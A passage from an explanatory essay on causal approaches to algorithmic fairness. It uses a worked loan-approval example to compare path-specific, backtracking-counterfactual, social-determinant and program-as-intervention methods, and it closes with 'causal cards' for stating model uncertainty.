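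A language model can also invent that file. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the standard fairness model to this case by replacing real-world mechanisms with the language model's own, one at a time. Suppose women earn $10,000 less than men in reality, but a language model asked to make up loan applicants gives the women $15,000 less. Even with the same lending formula, the effect of sex through income grows from 10 points to 15. This method helps locate an exaggerated stereotype, but it still divides the effect of sex into separate paths, so the objection to those paths applies here too.

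### Keeping the attribute fixed

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose a method that never changes anyone's sex or race. Loftus also co-wrote the earlier *Counterfactual Fairness*. The new method uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation the same and are used to find which different starting conditions would explain a different outcome.

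In one example, an employer hires everyone who belongs to the majority group or is qualified, so only minority applicants need to be qualified to get the job. We can describe this inequality without imagining a minority applicant as a member of the majority.

In the loan example, a woman's score is 15 + U₁ − U₂. The applicant has U₁ − U₂ = −2, so she scores 13 and needs $2,000 more income or a loan $2,000 smaller to reach the passing score of 15. A man's score is 20 + U₁ − U₂, so a man with the same unmodelled factors scores 18 and needs no change. The lender therefore requires U₁ − U₂ to be at least 0 for women but only −5 for men.

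Bynum and colleagues point out that this method doesn't assume modularity, because no one intervenes on any mechanism. It can't produce an impossible state either. If we ask what would explain a total test score of 1,300 instead of 1,200, the answer has to include a different score on at least one half of the test.

But someone still has to decide how to divide the extra 100 points. In this method, the researcher makes such decisions by choosing a distribution P(U* | U), which sets how much weight each alternative starting condition U* gets when the actual one is U. The researcher also has to decide which traits a person could change and how to measure the effort of changing them. Two researchers who choose differently could disagree about how unequal the opportunities are.

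Comparing our applicant with a man who has the same U₁ also assumes that a value of 2 means the same thing for both, which was the difficulty with the midwife. And backtracking can't establish whether the lender would have approved her if she had been a man, even if a court requires an answer.

### Modelling social conditions directly

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, would shift attention from people's attributes to the places and institutions around them. They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

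- It describes a shared context, such as a neighbourhood or school, and not an individual.
- Social forces, such as public investment, largely explain why it differs between contexts.
- If it is a total or average over a group of people, the boundaries of the group do not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postal area qualifies. An applicant's race doesn't, because it belongs to an individual, and a postcode doesn't, because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues note that one can improve the schools or the air quality within a postcode, but not the postcode itself.

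Changing school funding is a much clearer intervention than changing someone's race, and a government can carry it out. Tang and colleagues model college admissions with a rich and a poor region, where minority applicants are more likely to come from the poor one. They assume that within each region, race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are. A bonus for minority applicants would then help a minority applicant from the rich region but not a less prepared majority applicant from the poor region.

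This assumption excludes some of the discrimination that researchers want to study. If teachers in a poor region encourage white pupils more than Black pupils, race makes a difference beyond the effect of living in that region. The approach also can't detect a lender who treats two neighbours differently because of their names, since both live in the same conditions.

Interference is another difficulty, as in the earlier example where women's choices changed the share of women in mathematics. Tang and colleagues point out that raising one person's income also raises the neighbourhood's average income, which can affect everyone else there. Most causal models of fairness describe individuals separately and leave out these effects.

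Liu, Raji and colleagues, including Hu and Loftus, treat the introduction of a prediction program as the intervention in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). For the bank, this means comparing what happens to applicants under the program with what would have happened under its loan officers. This comparison doesn't require changing anyone's sex, and it measures results that matter to applicants. But the baseline is earlier practice, so a program with less unequal results than the loan officers' would look good even if it still disadvantaged women.

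### Causal models as approximations

People who use causal definitions of fairness can answer that every model simplifies. Kusner and colleagues want to take account of how all of a person's attributes are related "even if strong assumptions are necessary". *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* defends causal models as a way to make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. A bank that deletes the sex field also assumes something about how sex is related to income, without stating it.

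This defence works well when the doubt is about the size of an effect. Suppose our estimate is that our applicant would have earned 10 thousand dollars more as a man, but we are confident only that the difference lies between 7 and 13 thousand. Her score as a man would then be between 15 and 21, and the lender would approve her anywhere in that range. An approximate income equation is therefore enough to show that the program fails the test for her.

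The defence is weaker for the split into paths, because an estimate can be approximately right only if there is a correct value. If nothing would count as changing her sex for the purposes of pay but not of borrowing, there is no correct value for the score of 23 to approximate, and a wider margin of error won't help. The bank would have to justify the correction as compensation for unequal pay, not as an estimate of what would have happened.

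*Causal Humility* (2026) proposes that researchers publish a "causal card" stating which causal models they considered and which variables have a disputed meaning. Its example uses a standard US income dataset and three candidate models. No path from race, sex, age or marital status to salary had all its arrows clearly directed in all three models. The card also states that the causal or moral interpretation of education, occupation and marital status may vary between accounts of society. A court could see from such a card that a reported direct effect of sex depends on treating occupation as separate from sex, and could ask the researchers to defend that choice.
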